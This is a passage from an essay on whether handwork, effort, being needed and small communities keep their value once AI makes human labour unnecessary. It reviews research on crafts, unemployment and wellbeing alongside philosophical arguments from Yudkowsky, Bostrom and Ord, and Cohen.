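Handwork had no clear advantage, however. The effect was 0.63 for things people made physically and 0.53 for things they made or designed in other ways, mostly on a screen, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect was weaker for 3D-printed objects than for others (0.34 against 0.61). That would fit the idea that tools can do too much of the work, but only seven studies used 3D-printed objects, and this difference could also be due to chance.

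Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Pelled found that it was stronger where people felt more ownership of the product, and suspects that effort merely triggers that feeling. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) also points to ownership. But in *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood found that children aged five and six who built foam monsters by sticking on pieces valued their own monster above an identical one even if they had to leave it on a museum wall. Attaching ten pieces instead of five made no difference. Marsh and colleagues suggest that children come to see what they make as part of themselves.

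This gives the claim about recognition some support, but none of the experiments tests the value of skill or of resistant materials, because people only had to follow instructions. It also suggests that a little participation can produce much of the feeling. Norton and colleagues give the example of American cake mixes in the 1950s, which sold better after manufacturers required cooks to add an egg, though there were probably other reasons. Similarly, if a household machine made a chair and left its owner to fit the last rung, she might love the chair but would learn almost nothing about making one.

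### Crafts, gardens and wellbeing

People who do arts or crafts report slightly better lives. *Creating arts and crafting positively predicts subjective wellbeing* (Keyes, Gradidge and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 7,182 adults in England from 2019 and 2020. On scales from 0 to 10, those who had done any art or craft in the past year scored 0.09 higher for life satisfaction, 0.13 higher for happiness and 0.22 higher for feeling that their lives were worthwhile, after adjusting for age, sex, health, employment and the wealth of the area. The study found no link with anxiety or loneliness.

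The differences are small. By comparison, a one-step drop on a five-point scale of general health was associated with a fall of 0.57 in people's sense that life was worthwhile. The survey also counted photography, film-making and computer art as crafts, and did not distinguish someone who had knitted once from someone who knitted daily. Above all, it questioned people only once, so it can't rule out that happier people are more likely to take up a craft.

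Studies that follow people over time are less encouraging. *Does arts and cultural group participation influence subsequent well-being?* tracked 9,511 older people in Japan and 3,133 in England. In Japan, joining an arts or cultural group was associated with a tiny rise in the share of people satisfied with their lives, from 86.0% to 86.4%. In England there was no such rise, and participants later had slightly more symptoms of depression. These groups did many things besides craft, so the results are weak evidence about woodwork in particular.

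Gardening offers better evidence of cause and effect, because researchers have randomly assigned people to do it. In *Effects of a community gardening intervention on diet, physical activity, and anthropometry* (2023), Litt, Alaimo and colleagues recruited 291 adults from waiting lists for community gardens around Denver. About half got a plot, seeds and an introductory course, and the rest waited a year. Stress and anxiety fell more among the gardeners between spring and autumn. The estimated gains in exercise (about six minutes a day) and fibre intake could have been due to chance.

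Plots were assigned at random, so happier people could not have selected themselves into the gardening group. But stress and anxiety were secondary outcomes that people reported themselves, knowing whether they had a plot, and those still waiting for one may have been disappointed. The gardeners also got fresh air, exercise and new acquaintances, any of which could have helped. Everyone in the trial had wanted to garden, so it cannot show how gardening would affect people who don't want to.

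*Evidence on the contribution of community gardens* summarises a small Dutch experiment that put community gardeners under stress and then assigned them to half an hour of gardening or reading. Those who gardened ended up in a better mood and with less of the stress hormone cortisol than those who read. But the readers were indoors, and all the participants already liked gardening.

*The role of arts engagement in reducing cognitive decline* describes a study in which 17 people did ceramics and 12 did creative writing. Compared with people who did neither, the ceramics group gained in interest in life and sense of mastery, but the writing group did not. This comes close to testing directly whether handwork offers something other creative effort does not, but groups that small could easily differ by chance.

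### The drudgery in the history of handwork

Most people who have worked with their hands did not choose to. They include slaves who cut sugar cane and children who worked in mills. In *The Path to Power* (1982), Robert Caro describes life on Texas farms before electricity and cites a federal study of how much water farm families used. Pumping and carrying a year's supply by hand took 63 eight-hour days and 1,750 miles of walking. The job often fell to women, who then had to do the laundry with the water they had carried.

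Arendt's distinction between labour and work does not answer this objection. Carrying water is labour, since it leaves nothing behind, but work, which produces lasting things, could be as bad. In nineteenth-century England, women and children forged nails at home for very little money. They had a resistant material, a real skill and a product that lasted for decades, but their lives were miserable. Those three things are not enough to make work good when a person is exhausted, poor and unable to stop.

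Some of the best-known admirers of handwork could have given it up. Morris had inherited money, Sturt owned the wheelwright's shop, and Crawford had been to graduate school. They may still be right about handwork, and Crawford had enjoyed electrical work since he was fourteen, but their enjoyment is weak evidence of how the work felt to people who had no other choice. Crawford acknowledges that praise of craft has served employers. He cites the historian Jackson Lears, who argued that American craft enthusiasts shifted their attention from working conditions to the worker's frame of mind, which let them praise any job, however monotonous.

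Many people also dislike handwork even in good conditions. A critic complains in PopMatters' *Real men use their tools* that Crawford portrays people who don't work with their hands as "deracinated half men". A theory of the good life would be hard to believe if it implied this about a happy accountant.

Crawford disputes the claim that workers were glad to escape skilled handwork. When Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913, so many men quit that the company had to hire 963 to add 100 to its workforce. They evidently hated work that required no thought. Yet Ford kept the line staffed by doubling wages, which suggests that many people needed the money or wanted it more than satisfying work. With abundance, they would not have to choose between the two.

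### Whether chosen work is serious enough

A defender of handwork can reply that only *chosen* work is worth preserving, and that machines should do the rest. This argument is stronger in a world of abundance than it was in Morris's time, when one person usually had the leisure to carve oak only because someone else carried the water. But a defender who makes it has to concede that most past manual work is not worth bringing back.

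Craft done as a hobby may also lack the seriousness that admirers praise. If Sturt made a bad wheel, a farmer's wagon could break down with a full load. Crawford is uneasy about hobbies that lack such consequences. He describes office workers of a century ago who pottered in basement workshops to refresh themselves for another week at their desks, and regards this as a way of putting up with modern work.

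In a world of abundance, most chosen handwork will not be serious in the sense that other people suffer when it fails. If the woman's chair broke, her brother might fall, but a machine might catch him. Work can also be serious in having a strict standard that the worker can't talk her way around, whether or not anyone needs the result. Amateur astronomers still grind their own telescope mirrors, though they could buy good ones. They can give up, but the surface has to be accurate to about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, and a simple optical test shows whether it is.

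Necessity helped people learn crafts by keeping them at it. Sturt had a business to run, so he had to keep making wheels even while he was bad at it. A hobbyist is free to stop and may give up after one bad chair. She could commit herself in advance, as Borgmann recommended for focal practices, or join a class whose members expect her each week. Some people would persist and many would not, as with hobbies now.

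Handwork may matter more for a while than it will in the long run. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks, most of them done on computers. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with more creativity, happiness and freedom. If AI takes over these tasks while robots are still catching up, more of the satisfying work that remains may be manual. Crawford thought that plumbing and car repair varied too much to be reduced to a routine. That variety may give such trades some extra years, but it wouldn't protect them from a robot that could handle it.

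In the long run, manual work looks like a valuable but optional part of a good life. People can get every benefit of making a chair from other activities. Programmers have to accept correction, musicians spend years on a skill, and novelists can recognise themselves in books that outlast them. Handwork is unusual in combining these benefits with physical effort and in being open to people with no gift for mathematics or prose. For someone who thinks best with a tool in her hand, the alternatives might be poor substitutes, but she may never find this out unless someone gives her the tool. That is a good reason to let every child try making something by hand, but not to make them continue.

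## Being needed, and groups small enough to matter in

Meeting someone's need is the only reward of making a chair that disappears completely once people can get a machine-made one for free. Nurses, bus drivers and grandmothers also like to feel needed, so the loss would extend well beyond people who make things. How much they would lose depends on what exactly they like about being needed.

### Useful, valued or irreplaceable

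A person is *useful* to others if they would be worse off in practical terms without what she does. She is *valued* if they care about her or are glad to have her. She is *irreplaceable* to someone if no substitute, however good, could give him what she gives him. A blood donor is useful to a patient who will never know her name. A retired doctor whose old colleagues love her visits is valued but no longer useful to the clinic. A father who walked out twenty years ago may be neither useful nor much valued, but nobody else can make peace with his daughter for him.

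Abundant AI threatens people's usefulness because most work can be done without them. A bus driver can stay at home and the bus will still run. Her brother can be as fond of her as before, though, and no machine grew up with him as she did. It is harder to know whether people will still feel valued once they are no longer useful. An adult whose family loves her but never asks her for anything may start to feel like a guest in her own house.

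### What the people of Marienthal lost

In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and their colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. Nobody had a job in about three-quarters of its families. People had far more time to read, but they borrowed only about half as many library books as before. The researchers timed villagers on the main street and found that the men walked more slowly than the women and stopped more often. The women had lost their wages too, but they still had households to run. One of them said that the day she returned to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

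Jahoda later argued that jobs supply five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a share in purposes larger than one's own. The psychologist David Fryer replied that poverty causes much of the harm of unemployment, because people without money can't plan or control their lives. The Marienthal study could not separate the two effects, since the families had lost their income along with their work.

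Both theories seem to be partly right. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on people without jobs, including an Australian survey that compared the two. In the survey, financial strain best predicted low wellbeing. Lack of status, daily structure and shared purpose also mattered, but lack of social contact and regular activity did not. In Denmark, which has generous welfare, people who lost their jobs when a workplace closed had a 79% higher death rate that year, and it was still 11% higher twenty years later. But Danish benefits don't replace a whole wage, so this doesn't quite show what happens when people lose work and keep their income.

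### Work or cash in a refugee camp

An experiment can separate the two. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh into three groups. The first group got a job for eight weeks. About three days a week, they spent roughly two and a half hours a day walking around their part of the camp four times and counting what their neighbours were doing. The second group received the same pay for answering a weekly survey, and the third received only a small fee for the survey.

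The job raised an index of mental wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the small fee. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could have been due to chance. Depression severity fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. For comparison, refugees who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar were 0.26 standard deviations more depressed than those who had not. After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week. About 70% were willing to work it unpaid, and 55% still preferred unpaid work when they could instead have earned 200 taka, roughly their average savings, by answering a short survey.

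Boredom doesn't seem to explain this, since people who had been more idle beforehand gained no more than others. Giving workers a calendar of their shifts made no difference either. The clearest clue was how people ranked themselves against the person who brought the most value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher after working and lower after receiving cash, although their families got the same money either way. Women ranked themselves higher in both cases. This suggests that the men minded failing as breadwinners, and that a society that no longer expected men to earn might spare them much of the harm.

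Hussam and colleagues point out that the refugees could have organised a similar activity for themselves but hadn't. Being asked by someone else may be part of what makes work valuable. If so, private hobbies are less likely to replace it. The setting was extreme, however. Bangladeshi law barred the refugees from formal jobs, 78% of them had symptoms of depression at the start, and the work was light and the employer kind.

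### One day a week

People may need surprisingly little work to get the benefit. *A shorter working week for everyone* (Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used surveys that followed British adults between 2009 and 2018, with 156,734 observations of 84,993 people. It compared each person's mental health at times when they worked different hours, which excludes fixed differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament. It also adjusted for household income and health.

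The table shows how many points people gained on a 36-point mental health scale when they moved into work. "Inactive" people were not looking for a job, often because they were ill or caring for family.

| Before the job | Gain from working up to 8 hours a week | Gain from working 36 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed men | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Unemployed women | 0.93 | 1.16 |
| Inactive men | 0.38 (could be chance) | 0.64 (could be chance) |
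| Inactive women | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Kamerāde and colleagues found that unemployed women got most of the benefit of a full-time job from one day's work a week or less, and unemployed men got over half. Among people who already had jobs, no number of hours was clearly best. Life satisfaction followed a less clear pattern. It rose for men who worked a few hours, but for women it rose noticeably only at 20 to 24 hours.

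The gains are small, and nobody assigned the jobs at random. Someone recovering from depression may take a small job because she already feels better, although the researchers found little sign that mental health predicted later hours. If the gains are real, they support Keynes's idea of sharing out the remaining work, since even a five-hour week might be enough. They do not show whether the work has to be useful. A shop assistant might benefit just as much from a few hours' work if the shop could easily manage without her.

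### People who can afford not to work

Most lottery winners stay in their jobs. Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite American and Swedish studies in which 85% to 89% of winners did so, even though the average prize in one study was worth $7.2 million in 2026 money. Swedish winners often cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave. But their employers still needed the work done, and it is harder to guess how many winners would stay if their employers only pretended to need them.

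Retired people usually do well without a job. More than 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. A study that followed people into retirement found that about 70% hardly changed in wellbeing, 25% dipped and recovered, and 5% improved. The exceptions are mostly among the 20% to 30% who say they had to retire, for example because of illness or a layoff. People who had to retire do worse than those who wanted to, even after researchers adjust for health and income. In a study of mothers, those who stayed at home but wanted a job were the worst adjusted, worse even than those who worked only for the money and would rather have been at home.

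Chan and colleagues conclude that choice matters greatly, possibly more than whether a person works. But abundance would limit this choice. A nurse could keep nursing if she wanted to, but she could not choose to have patients who would suffer without her. In that respect everyone, however comfortable, would be like a person forced to retire.

The evidence may still overstate how unhappy people would be if nobody worked, because unemployed people today live among people who have jobs. A German study followed people who were out of work when they reached retirement age. Their life satisfaction rose when they became "retired" instead of "unemployed", although their income and daily routine hardly changed. A British study found that unemployment hurt people less if their partner, or many people of their own sex in the region, had no job either. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems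 to come from falling short of what others expect, and people wouldn't fall short in that way if nobody worked.

Studies of retirement may mislead in the opposite direction. Retired people often feel that they have earned their rest, and a generation that had never worked could not feel that. Many retirees are also still useful. Chan and colleagues report that older people benefit from as little as an hour of volunteering a week, and benefit more if they feel appreciated. In a world of deep redundancy, food banks would not need volunteers, if food banks existed at all.

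### Whether something better could replace a job

Danaher argues that people can find excellence, social contribution, community and status outside paid work, and that they would find more of them if jobs took up less of their time. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, distinguishes the claim that there are *other* sources of meaning besides work from the bolder claim that there are *better* ones. He accepts that rich alternatives exist but denies that they make up for the loss of meaningful work. In his view, activities become meaningful to people through their particular histories, so an excellent source of meaning can still be out of reach for someone whose life has formed around something else.

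Suppose a man has driven the same rural bus for thirty years. He knows which passengers need a hand on the steps, and people in four villages know him as the driver. When the bus becomes self-driving, someone suggests he take up pottery. Pottery may well be a better activity than driving a bus, but he has no history with it, and nobody in the villages knows him as a potter. Even if he comes to enjoy it, he has still lost something, just as a widower who remarries happily has still lost his first wife, though the driver's loss is smaller.

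Scripter's argument is persuasive for the driver but not for the driver's granddaughter, who can build her life around pottery from the start if she grows up after AI has replaced bus drivers. He limits the argument to the period in which AI is displacing many workers while others still have jobs, and there it gives a good reason to slow the change down or let older workers finish their careers. It gives little reason to object to a world without work once people have settled into it. Danaher's list has a different weakness in that world, because social contribution could not easily survive if machines contributed everything, though people could still find excellence, community and status in leisure.

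The economist Tyler Cowen expects almost the reverse problem for some decades. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicts that people will be "drenched in meaning", to the point of exhaustion, because they will have to rebuild every institution around AI. He notes that America took forty years to make good use of electricity. AI has made him busier, and at 64 he doubts he will ever see the extra leisure it should eventually bring. He expects many people to work gathering data for AI systems, taking part in medical experiments, and travelling abroad to help other countries adopt AI in ways they like. AI might do this last job better, but he thinks people will want another human to listen to their concerns.

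Cowen doesn't expect mass unemployment, and he treats the world after the rebuilding as distant, so his talk doesn't answer the problem of deep redundancy. It does correct the assumption that people will feel useless as soon as AI can outperform them. But the meaning people find in the rebuilding may be badly distributed. He guesses that two-thirds of the well-paid professionals who prospered by following the rules could lose their position within about 25 years, while people obsessed with AI take over. The rebuilding could exhaust a 15-year-old founder while leaving a 50-year-old solicitor with nothing to do.

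He also expects people to care more about who made something. A machine could write a love song as good as Taylor Swift's, but it couldn't write one as a woman who had just got married. That preference protects people with an audience, but it would help the bus driver only if his passengers wanted him in particular, which is more likely in a small place where they know him.

### Why size might matter

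In *The Breakdown of Nations* (1957), the political scientist Leopold Kohr traced most social misery to things having grown too big, and proposed breaking up the great powers into small states. He liked the example of Liechtenstein, which then had fewer than 14,000 people. A citizen who wanted to see the prince there could ring the bell at the castle gate. Schumacher, who learned a lot from Kohr, was more moderate. He thought people needed small groups for action and large ones for ideas, and that he had to stress smallness only because his age worshipped bigness. He put the upper limit for a pleasant city at about half a million people.

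Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dunbar's Function*, adds two psychological arguments. The first, which resembles Kohr's, is that a hunter-gatherer who disliked a decision could argue with whoever had made it or leave with some friends, whereas an employee of a large company may not even know who wrote the rule that is causing her trouble. The second is that modern people compare themselves with billions of others, because the media constantly show them the richest and most beautiful.

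People are more likely to be the best at something in a small group. If a band of 50 people recognises 25 skills, with a different person best at each, half the band can be proud of being the best at something. If a world of eight billion people recognises 100,000 skills, at most one person in 80,000 can. People could invent more skills, but Yudkowsky thinks that being the best at playing tennis with a football would feel artificial.

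His evidence that comparison hurts is weaker. He says that Harvard students in a survey would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. But Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, the economists who ran the survey, found that only about half the respondents chose the lower income. A reader of the post also objected that people migrate in large numbers to countries where they will be near the bottom. They may do it for their children, but they evidently don't think rank matters more than everything else.

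Having a say is also less straightforward than Kohr's castle bell suggests. A small group lets a person see her influence, but it doesn't necessarily give her more influence on the world. Suppose everyone else votes by tossing a fair coin. In a village with 150 other voters, she has about a 1 in 15 chance of deciding the result. In a country with 60 million, she has about a 1 in 10,000 chance, and far less in most real elections, because they are rarely so close. On the coin-toss model, her vote is about 630 times less likely to be decisive than in the village, but if it is, it affects 400,000 times as many people.

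### Doubts about 150

People who write about the right size for a community often cite *Dunbar's number*, the claim that a person can maintain stable relationships with only about 150 others. As *Dunbar's Number* (2025) explains, the anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared 36 genera of primates and found that those with a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain lived in larger groups. If C is that ratio and N is the size of the group, his equation was

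log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 log₁₀ C.

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives a group of 148. Dunbar's margin of error ran from about 100 to 231. When Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021 with more data and newer methods, they got a range of 4 to 520 with one method and 2 to 336 with another. These ranges are too wide to rule out most theories of village life.

Yudkowsky had already called a literal reading of the number "more or less bogus". He noted that hunter-gatherer bands usually had 30 to 50 members, and that groups of players in the online game World of Warcraft held together best at about 50. The case for small groups holds even if the brain sets no limit, because time also limits how many friends a person can keep up with. Someone who is awake 16 hours a day has 112 hours a week, so she can't spend an hour a week alone with each of 150 friends. Abundance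 would let her come closer, since she would not have to go to work.

But small groups cannot solve the problem that AI adds, because in a band of 50 people with a capable machine, the machine is the best at all 25 skills. Members of a chess club don't mind that machines play better, because they compare themselves only with each other. Villagers might find it harder not to mind a machine that set bones and settled quarrels better than they could.

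### The people in Banks's Culture

The best-known fictional picture of such a world is the Culture, an interstellar society in novels by Iain M. Banks. Superintelligent machines called Minds run it, and its human citizens live for centuries in health and luxury. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, Banks (1994) wrote that people hate to feel exploited but "also hate to feel useless". To address this, he suggested that factories could need as much or as little human supervision as the citizens wanted to give. He also gave the Culture a branch called Contact, which does good works among less fortunate civilisations, so that citizens who merely enjoy themselves can feel useful through its work.

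Yudkowsky (2008), in *Amputation of Destiny*, thinks this fails. He compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, who could have defeated the witch without the four children meant to be the heroes. The Minds do not need the humans either, and could do Contact's work better and faster without them. *The Culture novels as a dystopia* describes the humans as closer to pets than to independent agents. Yudkowsky also argues that rescuing people cannot give life a lasting purpose, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue. That seems right, and a nurse or a cancer researcher should welcome that day.

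He asks readers whether they would rather have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds to displace them as the main characters. If so, he suggests keeping superintelligences off the "playing field" where people live, or making people with different emotions. One reader replied that the Culture needs its Minds to stop ambitious humans from seizing power. But a Mind could do that from a distance, much as an AI could enforce a few stable rules and otherwise let people run their own lives.

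Most people may never have been main characters in the sense of deciding where humanity goes. A peasant in the Roman Empire had no say in that, but she might still have been the most important person in her household. The emperor didn't cook her family's dinner, nurse her mother or tell her children stories, whereas a household machine could do all three. A Mind that deflects asteroids would take much less from her than one that puts her children to bed. For most people, how closely a superior intelligence is involved in their daily lives may therefore matter more than how superior it is.

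### What never depended on being the best

Even then, she would not lose her children's love the way a baker loses customers. Care, friendship and family never depended on being the best. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that people who love someone are not looking to "trade up" to a person with more of the same good qualities. A man doesn't replace a friend who tells dull stories when he meets someone wittier, and he would misunderstand friendship if he thought he should. Someone can be the person a sick friend wants at the bedside without being better than everyone else or than a machine.

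This reply answers the worry about comparison almost completely. It also preserves some usefulness, because the sick friend is worse off if the visitor stays at home. But a person can be irreplaceable and still rarely be wanted. If a machine listens more patiently at three in the morning, the friend may call it instead. He would still love the visitor, but she would have fewer chances to show or notice that she matters to him.

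Being needed more is not always better. Chan and colleagues report that older people who occasionally look after their grandchildren tend to have better mental health, while those who are the children's main carers are often more stressed. If a machine took the night shifts and the family still asked a grandmother to come, she might be left with the occasional childcare that does her good.

New friendships may be more at risk than old ones. Neighbours often get to know each other because one needs a ladder or someone to feed the cat, and they become friends through the favour. If every house had a machine to help with these things, neighbours wouldn't have to ask each other. Practical need isn't essential to friendship, since people also make friends in choirs and football teams. But a shy man who needed a ladder had to speak to his neighbour, and he might never join a choir, which mostly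 attracts people who already want to sing with others.

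## The case that these goods will become obsolete

Neighbours who stop borrowing ladders lose something only if they still have reason to want what the borrowing gave them, and they may not. Achievement, self-reliance, understandable tools, handwork and being needed matter to people who grew up with scarcity, but someone born after the singularity might think of them as people now think of skill with a flint axe. Four arguments support this view: people praised effort because they couldn't avoid it, their attachment to present limits is a bias, technology could remove the needs that effort satisfies, and very different minds could enjoy much greater goods.

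### The fox and the grapes

In an old fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster named a 1983 book after the fable. In its chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), he calls a preference *adaptive* if a person has adjusted it to fit what she can get. Such preferences are a problem for any theory on which society should give people what they want. The fox thinks he loses nothing by going without the grapes, but he thinks so only because he can't have them.

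A critic of human-scale life can make a similar argument about people who praise effort. For most of history people had to work hard to eat, and people who can't escape a burden have a motive to call it good for them. Offering them an escape is one way to find out whether they mean it.

Many people seem to leave older ways of life when they can. Farming's share of the world's jobs fell from 44% in 1991 to 27% in 2019, according to Voronoi's *The Service Sector now Represents about Half of Global Employment* (2024). Even in the European Union, where few farm workers were left, it fell from 5.2% to 3.9% in the decade to 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU farm workforce shrinks as agriculture share falls sharply* (2026). In *The Choice of Cities*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes how hundreds of millions of people each decade leave villages for cities, where many live in slums.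 He writes that they could stay, with the same tools, traditions and family support their parents had. In *The World Without Technology*, he adds that any adult could be living with a tribe of hunter-gatherers within 48 hours, but no one goes.

This evidence doesn't show much about whether people value effort itself. Farm employment falls when a farmer buys a combine harvester and dismisses ten labourers, whether or not they liked the work. Kelly's migrants were choosing between whole ways of life. The Bedouin herders he quotes moved into concrete flats because the old life had no medical care and no schools, and they still went back to the desert to "taste the old life". He also cites a survey of 25 hunter-gatherer tribes in which 37% of children died before they were 15. A mother could refuse that life to protect her children and still enjoy weaving baskets. Abundance would let people choose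 such things separately, since herders could have a clinic in the desert.

Kelly argues in *The Unabomber Was Right* that people's continued embrace of technology is further proof that its gains exceed its losses. But he concedes there that a technology can start as an option and become hard to refuse, as Illich said of the car. A technology's spread therefore doesn't show that people prefer the world it creates.

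Such arguments infer what people value from what they choose, a method economists call *revealed preference*. The method is unreliable when people are tempted. A man who means to cook but orders a takeaway on five tired evenings has not chosen to give up cooking, and he might gladly pay for a class that made him do it. Some evidence also points the other way, since most lottery winners keep working when they could afford to stop.

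The idea of adaptive preferences doesn't help the critic much either. The woman with the bean patch can have free beans whenever she likes, so a lack of alternatives can't be why she praises gardening. Even a love of work that began in necessity may be sound. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, separates adaptive preferences from what Elster called *character planning*, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately learns to like what she has. Colburn argues that an adaptive preference undermines autonomy because its real cause must stay hidden from the person who holds it. The fox who thinks the grapes are sour because he can't reach them could hardly go on thinking so once he saw why he did. A Victorian baker who had to bake, and decided to learn to love it, knew the cause of her preference, so it didn't undermine her autonomy in this way.

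People born into abundance might also behave like the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them. Useful effort would be unavailable to them, so they would have a motive to call it drudgery. If they said they didn't miss being needed, their testimony would be no more reliable than a peasant's praise of ploughing. The best witnesses would be people who had lived both ways and could go back to either, but no such people would exist if everyone had given up the older way.

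The argument therefore weakens the necessity reading, because the traditional praise of effort is poor evidence that every good life needs it. It also weakens the presence reading, since few people may want to live in the villages that would satisfy it. The option reading still holds, because an unpopular option can be worth having. So does the safeguard reading, because a town may need people who can work a pump even if nobody enjoys doing it.

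### Would more effort be better?

People may also like the present amount of effort simply because it is the present amount. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, define *status quo bias* as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those used to reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3% chose to keep their service, and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

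The *reversal test* is a way to detect the bias by asking someone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in one direction whether it would also be bad to change it in the other. If she says yes, she is claiming that the quantity is at a *local optimum*, where any small change makes things worse. Few of the possible values can be local optima, so the present one is unlikely to be one by chance, and she needs to explain why it would be. In Bostrom and Ord's main example, intelligence, people who think it would be bad to make everyone cleverer seldom want to make everyone less clever.

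The test applies easily to effort. Suppose people now have to spend 50 hours a week on jobs and chores, and someone thinks it would be bad if they had to spend only 10. If she doesn't think 90 would be better, she has to explain why 50, which is largely an accident of present technology, should be about right.

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might offer, and none of them does much to justify keeping effort at its present level. Evolution may have brought the human heart close to its best size, but the working week isn't a product of evolution and has changed a great deal in two centuries. The transition may be very hard, as it is for a bus driver who loses the job of a lifetime, but the hardship falls mainly on one generation. The change may be risky, but that is a reason to keep old skills only until the danger has passed. A change might also benefit new people instead of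 those who exist now, but people who work less are still the same people.

Her better answer is that she never meant to defend 50 hours. She may think that 10 hours would be better than 50 and that none would be worse than 10. This fits the British finding that unemployed people got much of the benefit of a full-time job from a day's work a week or less. Status quo bias can't explain her view, because she wants to change the status quo. Bostrom and Ord accept that such views can pass the test. They also note that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and going from 50 hours to none is the largest cut possible. The last few hours may matter in a way the others don't, because once they go, nobody needs anything from anyone. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose.

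Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version, the *double reversal test*, which a thought experiment about effort can illustrate:

1. A blight doubles the work of growing food.
2. Engineers build machines that halve the work, so people work as long as they did before the blight. Nobody objects.
3. Years later the blight disappears. With the machines, people would now have to work only half as long as before.
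4. Should they smash the machines to keep their hours up? Almost everyone would say no.

But people who keep the machines end up just where they would have been if they had built them without a blight. So if it is good to keep the machines, it would apparently have been good to build them even without a blight. If the same thing happened ten times, a 50-hour week would shrink to about three minutes, and anyone who thinks that is too little work must say when people should have started smashing the machines.

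However, people may be reluctant to smash the machines for another reason. Smashing them would force everyone to toil, including people who hate it, for the benefit of those who miss being needed. That would be wrong even if something valuable had disappeared. The double reversal test is therefore a strong argument against making people work, but it doesn't show that a world without necessary effort has lost nothing. Together, the two tests refute the claim that good lives need roughly today's amount of toil, but they are much weaker against the view that good lives need a little toil.

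### Keeping things because they already exist

A preference for what already exists may not be a mistake. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen was a socialist, and by conservatism he meant preserving things like statues and colleges, not party politics. If a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine old one, Cohen thinks that anyone who does this happily has valued the old statue only for the beauty it contains.

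Cohen gives three grounds for the bias, according to a review of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other*. People can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not just for how much value it has. A thing can matter to someone because of her relationship with it. And people should take some things as they come instead of reshaping everything. Cohen admits that people with this bias give up some value to keep the valuable things they already have. He calls it an "expensive taste" in a passage quoted in the blog post *Question of Conservatism* (2008).

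If Cohen is right, a person can prefer the status quo without claiming it is the best option. A town could keep a 90-year-old bakery while admitting that a machine would make better bread, and the reversal test would not expose any error. The blog post agrees that nobody would want to swap the people they love for strangers they would get on with even better. But it suggests that love is a fortunate distortion of people's preferences, and doubts that this distortion should become a principle.

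Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, argues that Cohen's principle applies to too many things, since nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could follow. The principle also gives no reason to restore what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, an Oxford college that Cohen liked to use as an example, turns into a Christian rock label. If the label had some value, Cohen's principle would give people a reason to keep it but not to bring back the college.

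In Samuel Scheffler's version, which Nebel also discusses, people have reason to preserve valuable things that they themselves value. This accommodates the sandcastle, since people value it partly as something that will wash away. But neighbours who don't care about handwork then have no such reason to keep the town's last workshop open. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that many of Cohen's cases need no special principle if a thing's history is part of its value. For example, a perfect new chair may be worth less than the one the woman's grandmother made.

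All these views protect particular things, such as a workshop, a choir or a family's way of baking, rather than effort in general. The protection may also end, because if everyone forgot the wheelwright's trade, a revived one would be largely a new thing. McPherson's view in *Existential Conservatism* might reach further, since he defends an affirmative and appreciative stance towards the given world. But that world includes leukaemia, so people still have to decide which parts of it deserve appreciation. Cohen's argument therefore supports the presence reading for crafts and communities that still exist when abundance arrives, and gives people a reason not to let them disappear through carelessness.

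### Switching off boredom

In a world of deep redundancy, people might no longer want these goods. *Malleability* is the ability to use technology to change human desires, moods and capacities at will. With enough of it, a woman who found her days empty could switch off her boredom, or remove her wish to be useful, instead of finding something to do.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom names five sources of value that he thinks would remain after machines had solved every practical problem. Only some of them have much to do with human-scale life.

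| Source of value | What it means | Does it need human-scale life? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonic valence | How good life feels | No |
| Experience texture | What people experience, such as beauty or understanding | No, and enhanced minds might do better |
| Autotelic activity | Doing things for their own sake | Not necessarily, though people must do the things themselves |
| Artificial purpose | Goals that people adopt to have something to strive for | Only if they agree to keep to human limits |
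| Sociocultural entanglement | Purposes that come from ties to other people and traditions | Partly, since it needs particular people and shared customs |

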